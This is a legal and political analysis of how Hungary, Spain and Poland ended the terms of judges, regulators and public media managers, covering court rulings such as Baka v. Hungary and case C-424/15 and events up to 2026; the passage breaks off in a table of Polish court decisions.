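Article 6 of the Convention guarantees access to a court in disputes about civil rights, which can include disputes over a public official's employment. Under the Court's earlier case law, a state can deny an official this access only if its law expressly excludes the post or category of staff from the courts and the exclusion is based on objective grounds.

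Hungarian law allowed Baka to challenge a dismissal before the Service Tribunal, but his term ended automatically when the new constitution took effect, so there was no decision to challenge. Only an ordinary statute had ended his vice-president's term, so the vice-president could go to the Constitutional Court. The provision ending Baka's term was also in the transitional provisions, which had constitutional rank, and he argued that not even the Constitutional Court could review it.

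Hungary replied that its law did exclude Baka from the courts, and that it was unreasonable to expect a legislature to say expressly that courts may not review a measure when everyone knows that they cannot. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument and looked at the law as it stood before the removal, when a court president could still contest a dismissal. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could dismiss any official through a special law that no court may review, and then rely on that law to deny the official a hearing. The Court also doubted that a law aimed at one person was compatible with the rule of law.

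This reasoning matters for other officials whose terms end by statute or constitutional amendment, who also have no dismissal to contest. But the Court did not explain what a Hungarian judge should have done for Baka. A judge who found his removal unjustified would have had to set aside part of the constitution. The Article 6 violation was procedural, since the article gave Baka a right to a hearing but did not guarantee that he would keep his post.

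### Freedom of expression

The Court found that Baka lost his post because of his criticism, so it treated the removal as an interference with his freedom of expression under Article 10. The government said it had acted to protect the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. The Court accepted that a state may change how it elects its chief justice for that purpose, but not that judges could be made more independent by removing a sitting court president for reasons that were not in the law and were unrelated to incompetence or misconduct.

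As a fallback, the government argued that any employer choosing the head of a reorganised body may consider what the candidates think of the reorganisation. That may be true of a company, but by making this argument the government came close to admitting a link between Baka's opinions and his removal, which it otherwise denied.

A smaller panel of the Court had already ruled unanimously for Baka in May 2014. It stressed that commenting on judicial reform was his duty as well as his right, and that fear of such a sanction could discourage other judges from criticising the authorities. The government saw no such danger because Baka had remained a judge. But the threat of losing the presidency could still deter a court president from speaking about a reform, even if she would keep a lesser post.

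### Compensation and dissents

The Grand Chamber found both violations on 23 June 2016, by fifteen votes to two. It ordered Hungary to pay Baka €70,000 for his losses and €30,000 for his legal costs. It did not reinstate him, and his original term had already ended on 22 June 2015.

Aleš Pejchal and Krzysztof Wojtyczek dissented. Wojtyczek distinguished the rights of individuals from the powers of state bodies, and doubted that a chief justice who comments officially on legislation is exercising a personal freedom. The majority's approach seems better in practice, because officials who can lose their posts for doing their duty need some protection. Still, the objection has some merit, because Baka spoke for the courts, and the people with the most to lose from his removal were probably those who might one day need an independent judge.

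### Whether the judgment was too narrow

The legal scholars David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová similarly argue that the Court's judgment treated a structural attack on the judiciary as one man's grievance. Baka, whom Orbán removed, was the country's most important court president, the head of its judicial council and Orbán's most vocal critic. They argue that governments in Central and Eastern Europe gain lasting control of judges through court presidents and judicial councils, because court presidents there have very broad powers. The Grand Chamber did not address those powers. They also think that the Grand Chamber blurred the meaning of the rule of law and did not base its reasoning firmly on its earlier case law.

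They are right that a finding about Baka's speech did not change who ran the Hungarian courts. But their analysis also gives some support to part of the Hungarian reform. They think nobody should lead both the supreme court and the judicial council, because so much power in one post makes it more tempting to install a loyalist. Hungary separated the two posts in 2012, though Baka objected that the new head of court administration would have excessive powers.

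There are good reasons for the Court's approach. Individuals bring cases to Strasbourg about their own rights, and the Convention gives nobody a right to hold public office. Relying on freedom of expression let the judges examine the motives for the reorganisation and reject the government's explanation, which a purely procedural ruling would not have done. One of the majority, Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos, wanted to go further and recognise that judges have a personal right under Article 6 to have their independence protected. The Hungarian government had denied that this right existed, and the majority did not adopt his view.

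Neither of Baka's two arguments fitted the vice-president, Lajos Erményi, well, because he had no duty to comment on bills and the Constitutional Court had heard his complaint. The Strasbourg court still ruled in his favour in November 2016, finding that Hungary had violated his right to private life. Kosař and Šipulová consider this a stretch, since he was still a Supreme Court judge on a decent salary. But an official who keeps quiet and then loses her post in a reorganisation can't easily rely on free speech, and may have no better argument than private life.

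### Compliance with the judgment

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, supervises compliance with the Court's judgments. Baka's case has been on its agenda since 2017, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2026). In March 2021 Hungary's justice minister told the Committee that the measures in the case all came from a one-time constitutional reform, according to a resolution on the legal database Lexploria. This implied that nothing similar would happen again.

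In March 2022 the Committee asked Hungary to let an independent court review any decision by parliament to impeach the president of the Kúria, according to Daily News Hungary's *EU court ruling not implemented in Hungary*. Hungary's judicial reform of May 2023 did not introduce this review. By April 2026 the Committee had adopted nine decisions on the case, but the relevant laws had not changed, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026). The government had announced a draft amendment that March, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee could not tell whether it concerned court review, judges' freedom of expression or both.

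Parliament never impeached Baka, so court review of impeachments, though useful, would not have protected him. In a more recent case, the Kúria's president suspended the leadership powers of one of its judges, András Kovács, for two years because he had criticised, outside the court, how it allocated cases. Unlike Baka, Kovács had a decision to challenge, and he sued. Two Budapest courts ruled for him in 2025, and he got his position back, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee reported.

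When the Committee of Ministers examined Baka's case again in June 2026, Hungary had a new government, as Péter Magyar's Tisza party had won a two-thirds majority in April. On 13 July parliament amended the Fundamental Law to end the term of the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, immediately. The same amendment restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them from office, and changed the rules for electing and removing court leaders, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026). On 11 August parliament elected Baka, with 140 votes, to succeed Sulyok, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026).

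Baka became head of state because a constitutional amendment had cut short Sulyok's term. Magyar argued that the voters had given him a mandate to replace Orbán-era officials, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian president suffers major setback as Constitutional Court sidelines petition* (2026). Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considered the removals dangerous but necessary for the rule of law. A head of state does not decide lawsuits, so Sulyok's removal did not threaten judicial independence as Baka's had. But like Baka, Sulyok had no dismissal to appeal, because the constitution had ended his term.

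The new majority has so far treated the Kúria's current president, András Zs. Varga, differently. In July, Mandiner reported that sitting court leaders might be able to finish their terms, which run to 2028 and 2030 (*Megy a fejvakarás a Tisza-kormányban, hogyan mozdítsák el székéből a Kúria elnökét*, 2026). According to Haász (2026), six members of the National Judicial Council asked Baka, as head of state, on 2 December to examine whether Varga was unworthy of his office and to consider starting proceedings to remove him (*Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök*). The council had objected that day to how Varga appointed judges and court leaders.

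The Kúria called the members' opinion irresponsible and arbitrary and said they had exceeded their powers, according to Mohos (2026, *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*). Magyar has publicly called Varga a "janissary" of Orbán, according to Haász (2026, *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián*). If parliament removes Varga, he could cite that remark as evidence of a political motive, much as Baka cited the events of November 2011.

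## Merged regulators in Hungary (2010) and Spain (2013)

A government that merges several regulators has a better argument for new leadership than Hungary had when it replaced its data protection commissioner. The merged body does a wider job than any of its predecessors, needs one head instead of several, and may save money. Hungary merged its broadcasting and telecommunications regulators in 2010, and Spain merged eight bodies in 2013. Both mergers ended officeholders' terms early. Two of the Spanish officeholders sued, and the European Court of Justice had to decide how far a merger can justify such dismissals.

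### Hungary's new media authority

Until 2010 Hungary had a National Radio and Television Commission (ORTT), which supervised broadcasters, and a National Communications Authority (NHH), which regulated telephone and internet companies. Under the media law of 1996, each party group in parliament, including those in opposition, nominated a member of the ORTT.

Fidesz's new majority replaced that system with three laws before the end of 2010. According to The Orange Files' *Media Laws*, the first, Law 82 of 2010, created the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH in Hungarian). It took over the work of both older bodies. The other two followed in November and December and set the rules for media content and services.

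The merger ended the terms of the ORTT's members and of the NHH's board and president, Dániel Pataki. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán appointed Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, to head the new authority for nine years. In October 2010 parliament also elected her to chair the authority's Media Council, a five-member body that supervises the media market. The other four members, all nominated by the governing parties, also got nine-year terms. They included András Koltay, a law lecturer.

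A nine-year term outlasts two parliaments. This is normally an advantage, but if one party has chosen the whole board, the term mostly protects that party's appointees from being replaced after the next election.

### The case for the Hungarian merger

The government based its case for the merger on convergence. Television, telephone and internet services increasingly reach a household through the same cable, and two regulators with different rules can easily contradict each other. Britain and Italy already had a single regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications.

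The government also thought the ORTT had been too weak. In *Criticisms and answers formulated on the subject of the proposed media act*, it argued that a fine of a few hundred thousand forints would not stop a broadcaster with yearly revenue of tens or hundreds of millions from repeating an offence.

The ORTT was not a model of independence either. A board of party nominees, like the ORTT's, can share out favours among the parties as well as check them. László Majtényi, who had been Hungary's first data protection commissioner, resigned as the ORTT's chair in 2009 because he considered the award of two national radio frequencies unlawful.

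These are decent reasons for a new authority, but they do not explain the choice of members. Szalai had sat on the ORTT as a Fidesz nominee, so the government evidently did not think serving on the old board made someone unfit for the new one. It could have carried the other members over too, at least until their terms ended, and still completed the merger.

### The OSCE's objections

Within weeks, Dunja Mijatović, the media freedom representative of the intergovernmental Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sent the government a legal analysis by the media scholar Karol Jakubowicz, *Analysis and Assessment of a Package of Hungarian Legislation* (2010). In her covering letter she called the package "cause for very serious concern". According to the OSCE's *Hungarian media legislation severely contradicts international standards of media freedom* (2010), she warned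 that it would restrict media pluralism and abolish the autonomy of public-service media.

Parliament amended the rules in 2011 after pressure from EU institutions, but Mijatović was not satisfied. The amended law did not reflect the detailed recommendations the government had received from her on 28 February. The OSCE described the authority and the Media Council as "politically homogeneous" and objected to their unusually broad powers over the content of all media.

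The ORTT had members from every party group. The merger produced a "homogeneous" board, leaving the opposition with nobody on the body that awarded frequencies and imposed fines. Whether or not the government wanted the merger for that reason, it could not have had such a board so soon without ending the old members' terms.

The timing was also unlucky for Pataki and his colleagues. In November 2009 the EU adopted a rule against dismissing the heads of telecommunications regulators except on grounds fixed in advance, but member states had until May 2011 to put it into national law. Hungary merged its regulators between those dates. The same rule later determined the outcome of the Spanish case.

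### The Media Council after the 2026 election

Koltay returned in 2021 as the authority's president. President János Áder appointed him for nine years, and about a week and a half later parliament also elected him chair of the Media Council, according to Molnár's *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026). His term would have run until 2030, well past Tisza's election victory in April 2026.

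In June three Tisza members of parliament introduced a 54-page package on public media. They introduced it as individual members, so the government avoided a wider consultation, and parliament agreed to an urgent procedure, Serdült reported in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* (2026). The package would abolish MTVA, the organisation behind state television and radio, separate the news agency MTI from it and create new supervisory boards. Magyar promised real public media in place of party propaganda, according to Pester Lloyd's *Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026).

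The official gazette published the amended media law on Friday 26 June, and its termination clause took effect the next day. The clause ended the terms of Koltay as chair of the Media Council, the Council's other members and the heads of the two public media organisations, according to HVG's *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása* (2026). A government commissioner, Judit Grósz, was to arrange for interim heads to run the two organisations until the regular appointments.

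Koltay was still president of the authority, a separate post. He lost it on 1 July, when Magyar announced on Facebook that he had proposed Koltay's dismissal and that it took effect that day. Magyar gave no ground for the dismissal in the announcement. In a comment under the post, he wrote that Hungary was "on the way to independent public media", as quoted in Népszava's *Felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026). Tamás Sulyok, the head of state, formally dismissed Koltay less than two weeks before parliament ended Sulyok's own term.

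There was a serious case against Koltay and his colleagues. In *Kapuőrcsere*, Frank (2026) wrote that the media authority had become part of the political system, and gave the example of Klubrádió, a government-critical radio station that lost its frequency. The Media Council had cited legal rules in that decision, but critics doubted that it had applied them independently. Molnár mentioned that Koltay had said a violent Fidesz campaign video was not his authority's business. In November, Mucsi (2026) reported in *200 milliónyi jutalmat szavaztak meg maguknak a Médiatanács vezetői* that the Council's leaders had voted themselves 200 million forints in bonuses over five years, although the media law does not allow bonuses for members.

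If the report about the bonuses is right, it might have supported removing members for cause, a process in which each could have answered the charge. But it appeared more than four months after the termination clause removed all of them, regardless of what each had done.

The 2026 law was in one respect harder to justify than the 2010 merger. Parliament reorganised public broadcasting but kept the Media Council, with new rules for choosing its members, so their jobs did not disappear. Tisza's real argument was that Fidesz had captured the Council in 2010 and that only new members could make it independent before the end of the decade. That may be true, but Fidesz could have said something similar about the party nominees on the ORTT.

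The better defence of the 2026 law is that it also changed how future members get their seats. Serdült found that the bill followed European practice in many details, including boards with balanced representation and open competitions for leading posts, but that it also contained rules a few political appointees could abuse to undermine editorial independence. Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) welcomed parts of the reform but warned that it kept legal loopholes that had caused trouble before.

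Arguments about the new system began at once. In July the journalists' association MÚOSZ was left out of the body that nominates members of the Media Council. According to HVG's *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ* (2026), Tisza replied that this was not a political decision and simply followed from the law. That answer is weak because Tisza had just written the law. By September candidates were competing for the authority's presidency. Oláh (2026) reported in *Váratlanul visszalépett az NMHH egyik elnökjelöltje, durva indok áll döntése mögött* that one of them, Zoltán Szekeres, withdrew a day after describing his plans in an interview.

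### Spain combines eight bodies

Spain's parliament adopted Law 3/2013 on 4 June 2013, creating the National Commission for Markets and Competition (CNMC) and abolishing eight bodies: the competition authority, the regulators for energy, telecommunications, post, railways, gambling and airport charges, and a council for audiovisual media. The preamble justified the merger on the grounds that economies of scale and a consistent approach to all network industries would benefit consumers.

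Spain was in the middle of an austerity programme, and the government also wanted to cut spending. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich (2017), in *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities*, note that mergers like Spain's are common in Europe. The Netherlands combined its competition, consumer, energy, transport, post and telecommunications regulators, and Estonia has a similar body.

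The telecommunications regulator, the CMT, dated from 1996. In May 2011, Bernardo Lorenzo became its president and Xabier Ormaetxea a member of its board, both for non-renewable six-year terms. The government could remove them only for a conflict of interest, a conviction for an intentional crime, permanent incapacity or a serious breach of their duties. The European Court's judgment, the *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), gives these details. Both men had previously held political office, Lorenzo as a state secretary for telecommunications and Ormaetxea as a member of the Basque parliament.

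A different party came to power at the end of 2011. On 9 September 2013 its government appointed the president, vice-president and other members of the CNMC's board while Lorenzo and Ormaetxea were still in office. The CNMC opened on 7 October. Four days later the government adopted decrees removing the two men, who had served less than half of their terms. The official gazette published the decrees on 15 October, and they took effect retroactively from 7 October.

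The new board members received essentially the same protection against dismissal that the old ones had just lost. They sat in two five-member chambers, one for competition and one for regulation. According to Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, only one member of the competition chamber came from the old competition authority. The press accused the government of choosing people for their politics rather than their expertise.

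*Notas de jurisprudencia contencioso-administrativa* (Font i Llovet, Galán Galán and colleagues, 2017) lists the transitional rules in Law 3/2013. They covered pending cases, civil servants' posts, budgets, accounts, the collection of fees and the energy regulator's advisory bodies. The law also compensated the departing presidents and board members and restricted their next jobs, but no transitional rule allowed any of them to finish a term.

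### The lawsuit and the questions to Luxembourg

Members of other boards also lost their posts early, but only Lorenzo and Ormaetxea sued. They argued before Spain's Supreme Court that the government had removed them without a listed ground for dismissal, disciplinary proceedings or an explanation. They also objected to the retroactive date, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai* explains.

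They relied on the EU directive on electronic communications, as amended in 2009. The directive allowed a state to dismiss the head or board members of certain telecommunications regulators only if they no longer met the conditions for doing the job that national law had laid down in advance. The state also had to publish the dismissal and give the person its reasons. The rule applied to regulators that, like the CMT, set obligations for companies in advance or settled disputes between them.

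In July 2015 the Supreme Court suspended the case and asked the European Court of Justice whether the directive allowed Spain to merge a specialised telecommunications regulator into a general one. It also asked whether the 2014 ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner applied to telecommunications regulators, and whether a merger could justify ending their officeholders' terms early.

The second point was debatable because a data protection authority protects a fundamental right, often against the state itself, while a telecommunications regulator mostly deals with companies. Advocate General Yves Bot acknowledged that the two have different aims but saw no reason to treat ending a term early differently.

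### What the European Court allowed and forbade

In its ruling of 19 October 2016 in case C-424/15, the Court did not object to the merger. Under the directive, states may choose which body regulates telecommunications and organise their regulators as they wish, provided the new body is competent, independent, impartial and transparent and companies can appeal against its decisions. The Court left it to the Spanish court to check whether Law 3/2013 met these requirements, but remarked that it appeared to.

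Nobody disputed that the two men had lost their posts because of the merger, or that none of the listed grounds for dismissal applied. Under the directive's wording, that made the dismissals unlawful. The harder question was whether Spain's freedom to organise its regulators created an exception.

The European Court of Justice held in paragraph 47 that it did not. If a reorganisation alone could end a board member's term immediately, every member would risk dismissal for a reason not on the list. Even if only one member faced this risk, people could reasonably doubt the regulator's neutrality. The Court pointed out that these regulators have wide discretion when they grant rights to individual companies, settle disputes, control some prices and impose duties on firms with a strong market position.

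The Court's reasoning differs slightly from that in the Hungarian data protection case, where it stressed the risk that officials would comply with the government's wishes in advance. Here it put more weight on outside doubts about the regulator's neutrality. A phone company that has just lost a price dispute cannot easily believe that the regulator decided on the merits if the government could have closed the regulator the following month.

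In paragraph 50, the Court accepted that a state may merge regulators during their members' terms. This answers an objection Spain could raise, that the rule would prevent any reform of bodies with staggered terms, where some member's term is always running. But the state must then provide rules to ensure that the members' early departure does not harm their independence and impartiality, and Spain had provided none.

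This wording is looser than the Hungarian ruling, which required a full term. It could allow an early departure if the right safeguards exist, but the judges did not describe them. Generous severance pay or a seat on another public body might qualify.

### The arrangement Spain had used in 2011

Bot thought the outcome might have been different if Spain had provided a transitional arrangement, and he found a model in a 2011 Spanish law that had redesigned the boards of several regulators, including the CMT. Under that law, sitting presidents stayed until their terms expired, and the government chose successors only then. It appointed new ordinary members only once fewer than six members with unexpired terms remained. Vice-presidents also served out their terms, after which their posts disappeared.

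Lorenzo and Ormaetxea had received their own posts under these rules, which protected incumbents, but two years later they had no such protection themselves. The earlier rules also made it difficult for the government to argue that nobody had thought of the problem or that Spanish law had no tools for it.

The model does not fit a merger perfectly, however, because in 2011 each regulator survived and its president could stay in office. In 2013 the CMT was closing. The new board's ten seats were too few for all the members of the several old boards, and the merged body could not have half a dozen presidents.

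Spain could have kept the CMT's board in charge of telecommunications decisions until May 2017 while merging staff, buildings and budgets at once. It could also have given the incumbents some of the ten seats, or made the new board temporarily larger. Each option would have delayed part of the savings or made the first years more awkward. These drawbacks would have been modest compared with the cost of running eight regulators, most of which goes to staff and offices rather than board members' salaries.

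### The Supreme Court orders reinstatement

In its final ruling on 19 January 2017, the Spanish Supreme Court annulled both decrees. It ordered the state to reinstate the two men as members of Spain's telecommunications regulator and to pay their salaries, with interest, from their removal until their return. The official gazette published the operative part as Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017* (2017).

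Spain's Supreme Court read the European Court's loosely worded ruling strictly, as a duty to let incumbents finish their terms. Law 3/2013 provided compensation, but the Supreme Court found this "clearly insufficient" because it did nothing to let the two men complete their terms. The judges said that nothing had prevented transitional rules for this purpose, and that the need to save money in a crisis did not excuse their absence.

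This seems the better reading. Compensation protects a regulator's income and perhaps makes her a little less afraid of dismissal. But the government still gets a different regulator, and the public loses the person whose decisions the fixed term was supposed to protect. If compensation were enough, a government could end any fixed term early by paying for it with public money. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich also thought that money would not repair the breach of independence.

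The Supreme Court allowed either side to ask it to set compensation if reinstatement proved legally or physically impossible. Font i Llovet and colleagues call this realistic but are uneasy about it, because the case concerned the structure of a public institution as well as the interests of two people. They also note that the European Court had spoken so favourably of the new commission that the Spanish judges hardly needed to examine whether the merger itself threatened independence.

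### The return of Lorenzo and Ormaetxea

Both men returned in 2017. Some seats on the CNMC's board were due for renewal that year, and in September the government proposed Lorenzo and Ormaetxea for two of them, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2017). The cabinet approved the appointments on 22 September. The two men joined the board within a week, as CNMC (2017) announced, and the CNMC assigned them to its regulatory chamber, which handles telecommunications.

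Unlike in Jóri's case, nobody had to leave early to make room. This was possible only because the board had many seats and some were becoming vacant, whereas an office with a single head has no other seat to fill.

The remedy was also late and incomplete. Lorenzo and Ormaetxea had been out of office for almost four years, and their original terms would have expired in May 2017, four months before they returned. Lorenzo had been president of the CMT but came back as an ordinary board member, which was all the judgment required. The court also ordered the state to give them back pay, but the CNMC's announcement did not mention whether it was paid.

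Ormaetxea was still on the board in September 2023, almost ten years after his removal, when the CNMC decided to move him to the competition chamber. Three members voted in favour, three abstained and he voted against. In *Voto particular que emite el consejero Xabier Ormaetxea Garai* (2023), he argued that the move was illegal. The Supreme Court had ordered his reinstatement in the telecommunications regulator, which he took to mean that he could now sit only in the regulatory chamber. He also objected that the CNMC had already moved Lorenzo in the same way.

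He had an obvious interest in this reading, and a board that rotates its members cannot easily exempt two of them permanently. But the dispute points to a problem with merged bodies, where a member can keep a seat and a salary but lose the work that the fixed term was meant to protect, in this case decisions about telephone companies. Lorenzo had led a board devoted to telecommunications, but even if the government had transferred him to the CNMC in 2013, he would have had one of ten votes.

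### How much efficiency can justify

Some evidence suggests that the Spanish merger worked as intended. When the telephone company Telefónica bought the pay-television company DTS, the CNMC's competition officials could draw on the knowledge of its telecommunications regulators. Spain cited this in a report to the OECD as an example of the merger's synergies. Those who run a merged authority will naturally describe it favourably, but the example is plausible because the deal affected both television and telephone markets.

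Other evidence is less favourable. The old competition authority had imposed more than €450 million in fines in its last year, so the merger put an effective institution at some risk. When Spain set up the CNMC, it also moved the power to set electricity network tariffs from the regulator to the government, a change that had little to do with economies of scale. The European Commission formally asked Spain in September 2016 to move the power back. By then the governing party had agreed with another party to split the CNMC in two, and Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich expected it to be remembered as a failed experiment, but the plan to split it was not carried out.

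Judges are badly placed to decide whether a merger is efficient. They would have to forecast its costs and compare them with those of a system that no longer exists, and even governments acting in good faith often get such forecasts wrong. The European Court avoids this problem by accepting the merger and examining what happened to the people in office. In July 2016 it had similarly allowed Italy to apply public spending cuts to its telecommunications regulator, provided the cuts did not prevent the regulator from doing its work independently.

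A government that merges regulators to save money also loses little by letting a few board members finish their terms. If a minister believes the incumbents would sabotage the merger or defend their old institution's habits, she can put someone else in charge of the reorganisation and let the incumbents keep voting on individual cases.

If the EU rule had applied in 2010, Hungary's merger would probably have failed this test for the telecommunications regulators. The rule did apply by 2026, because the EU telecommunications code that replaced the directive kept the restriction on dismissals. The NMHH regulates both telecommunications and the media, so Koltay could have argued that he could be dismissed as its president only on grounds set out in advance.

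The protection depends on which sector an official regulates, so officials who lose their seats under the same merger law may not be equally protected. In 2013, EU legislation had explicit rules on the independence of telecommunications, energy and railway regulators but none for national competition authorities. A member of Spain's competition authority who lost her seat on the same day as Lorenzo, and for the same reason, would therefore have had a much weaker case.

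## Poland's public media companies, put into liquidation in 2023

In December 2023 a new Polish government replaced the heads of public television, public radio and the national news agency without an act of parliament, which the Hungarian and Spanish governments had needed to merge their regulators and remove the people who ran them. Because the state owned the Polish companies, the culture minister could put them into liquidation on its behalf. This removed their management boards, but the companies were still operating almost three years later. The government said it was undoing its predecessor's capture of the media, which had begun with a law that removed managers early.

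### The laws of 2015 and 2016

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won a parliamentary majority in autumn 2015 and amended the Broadcasting Act before the end of the year. The amendment ended the mandates of everyone on the public broadcasters' management and supervisory boards (Kowalczyk, 2017, *Regulations amending the Broadcasting Act partially unconstitutional*). Parliament did this through a termination clause, without abolishing the companies. The treasury minister chose the new managers, who no longer had to win a competition.

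The act also excluded the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) from these appointments. The constitution requires KRRiT to protect freedom of speech, the right to information and the public interest in broadcasting.

In June 2016 parliament moved the appointments again, to a new National Media Council of five members with six-year terms. The Sejm, the lower house, elects three members, and the president picks two from the opposition's candidates. This gave the opposition more representation than it had on Hungary's Media Council in 2010, but whoever controlled the Sejm when the terms began could choose most of the members. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Poland* (2026), a submission by four press freedom groups, describes the Council as dominated by political allies and members of parliament "by design".

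The Ombudsman and a group of members of parliament challenged the 2015 act. In *The Act amending the Broadcasting Act* (13 December 2016), five judges of the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously held that parliament could not exclude KRRiT from appointing and dismissing the broadcasters' managers, but left parliament to decide what form KRRiT's involvement should take. They accepted most of the rest of the act, including smaller boards and the end of competitions.

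The Ombudsman had also asked whether parliament could cut short the terms of managers already in office. The Tribunal discontinued that part of the case, so it never ruled on the question for Poland. The European Court of Justice had ruled on the same question two years earlier, in a case about Hungary's data protection commissioner.

The judgment also covered the 2015 act, not the June 2016 act, under which the National Media Council now made the appointments. PiS left the Council in place and did not give KRRiT its role back. According to Media Freedom Rapid Response, PiS used a legal ambiguity to block any reform.

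### The weeks before the takeover

During its eight years in power, PiS turned the television company TVP into a party mouthpiece, according to the news site Notes from Poland (2024). PiS lost its majority in the election of 15 October 2023, but the three members of the National Media Council whom the Sejm had elected could keep the party's managers in place until the middle of 2028, after the next regular election, because their terms had begun only in July 2022.

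PiS expected the new majority to bypass the Council. According to the annual report of the Council, itself a party to the dispute, the outgoing culture minister asked the Council on 23 November to approve a new rule in the companies' statutes (Rada Mediów Narodowych, *Informacja o działalności Rady Mediów Narodowych w 2023 roku*, 2024). The rule reserved the job of liquidator for members of the last management board and the head of the legal department, so a liquidation would have left the old managers or their lawyers in charge. The Council agreed four days later.

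PiS members of parliament also went to the Constitutional Tribunal. On 14 December, the day after Donald Tusk's government took office, the Tribunal ordered the state not to change the broadcasters' management boards or take any step towards liquidation until it had ruled. So PiS had tried to prevent a liquidation before the funding cut that the government later gave as its official reason for liquidating the companies.

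### The dismissals of 19 December

The Sejm acted five days after that order. KRRiT's *Public media still in crisis after two years of liquidation* (2025) gives a detailed timetable, though KRRiT is a party to the dispute, since the government bypassed it and its members had taken office under PiS. By its account, the Sejm voted at 10:13 p.m. on 19 December for a resolution on restoring legal order and impartiality in the public media. Before midnight the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, had held shareholders' meetings for TVP, the radio company Polskie Radio and the news agency PAP. He dismissed their management and supervisory boards, and the supervisory boards he appointed then chose new managers. A PiS member of parliament pointed out that this left 107 minutes for three meetings and the notary's records of them.

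A Sejm resolution is not a law, but the minister also cited the Commercial Companies Code, which lets a company's owner replace its boards. However, the Broadcasting Act applies that code only to matters the act doesn't regulate, and Polish law already specified who appoints the managers of public media. The National Media Council wrote that the government had no more right to make the appointments than to appoint "a new emperor of Japan".

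The best legal argument for the minister's actions relies on the Constitutional Tribunal's 2016 judgment, which found it unconstitutional to exclude the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) from appointments to the companies' boards. Parliament had never repaired the law. On this view, there was no valid rule on appointments, and the minister could fill the gap with ordinary company law.

This argument has a weakness, because Sienkiewicz did not involve KRRiT either. If the 2016 judgment made the Council's appointments invalid because they bypassed KRRiT, it is hard to see why his would be valid. He could reply that PiS appointees also ran KRRiT, so asking it would have been pointless. That may have been true politically, but the judgment contained no exception for such a case.

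The next morning TVP's news channel, TVP Info, went off the air, and viewers saw a historical drama series from another channel. Several news programmes were not broadcast that day. In the evening a presenter, Marek Czyż, spoke from a rented studio and promised viewers clean water in place of "propaganda slop". The new supervisory board had installed Tomasz Sygut as TVP's president, but on 26 December the National Media Council appointed Michał Adamczyk, and for a while both men claimed the post.

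### The veto and the liquidation

President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, considered the dismissals unlawful. On 23 December he announced that he had vetoed a bill that included money for the public media. Four days later Sienkiewicz put TVP, Polskie Radio and PAP into liquidation, and on 29 December he did the same with the 17 regional radio companies.

Citing the veto as his reason, he said in a statement in Radio Kraków's *Likwidator Polskiego Radia do pracowników* that liquidation would keep the companies operating after the president had stopped their funding. Moskwa's *Polish government dissolves public broadcasters in media row* reports that the ministry also said liquidation would help restructure the companies and avoid layoffs. Tusk offered to work with Duda and PiS on more balanced public media.

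Companies are not usually put into liquidation to keep them running, but the explanation isn't absurd. A broadcaster that has just lost much of its expected income may need someone with a clear mandate to deal with its creditors and staff. However, Duda had vetoed the money in response to Sienkiewicz's dismissals, so Sienkiewicz had helped cause the emergency he cited. He also needed a second legal basis for the change of management in case the first one failed, and the liquidation provided it.

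### How a liquidator replaces a management board

A company's owners can decide at a shareholders' meeting to close it. The Polish state held all the shares in these companies and the minister represented the state, so he was the sole voter. He named a liquidator for each company in the same resolution that ordered its closure.

From that moment the company has no president or management board. Under the companies code the liquidator performs their functions, as Polskie Radio explained in a statement published in Radio Lublin's *Sąd rejestrowy nie wpisał likwidacji Polskiego Radia do KRS* (2024). The company adds the words "in liquidation" to its name and asks a court to enter the change in the national company register.

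An ordinary liquidator then finishes the company's business, collects what others owe it, sells its property, pays its debts and has it struck off the register. Until it is struck off, the company remains the same legal person, so its contracts, licences and jobs continue. A liquidator who takes these steps slowly can therefore run it much as a president would. Paweł Majcher, the liquidator of Polskie Radio, told the staff that their daily work would not change and that the company would pay wages and grant leave as before.

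This method requires fewer legal provisions than the replacement laws in Hungary and Spain. The minister needed no termination clause, because opening the liquidation automatically removes the board, and no successor clause, because the company keeps everything it has. The liquidator resembles an interim head, except that there is no deadline for appointing a regular one.

The companies' statutes gave management boards four-year terms, but unlike the officials in the earlier cases, the removed managers were protected in December 2023 mainly by the rule that only the National Media Council could dismiss them. Liquidation gets around that kind of rule too, because the post lapses without anyone formally being dismissed.

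Liquidation does not remove the supervisory board, and this has caused trouble at TVP. In February 2026 KRRiT asked the ministry why members of TVP's supervisory board could not do their work, after they had complained that the company was keeping them away from its premises and documents. The ministry replied that a court was still deciding whether to register the board's new membership, according to KRRiT's *The Ongoing Sham Liquidation and Unresolved Problems* (2026).

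### What the courts decided

Polish courts keep the company register. A court registrar usually makes the first decision on an entry, and the company can then file a complaint. Because each company needed its own entry, several courts ruled on essentially the same question within a few months.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Constitutional Tribunal | Orders the state not to change the boards or open liquidations for now |
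| Early January 2024 | Registry court | Refuses to record the change of TVP's management |
| By 12 January | Courts in Warsaw, Gdańsk, Katowice and Kraków | Record the liquidation of four regional radio companies |
| 18 January | Constitutional Tribunal | Rules against both the dismissals and the liquidations |
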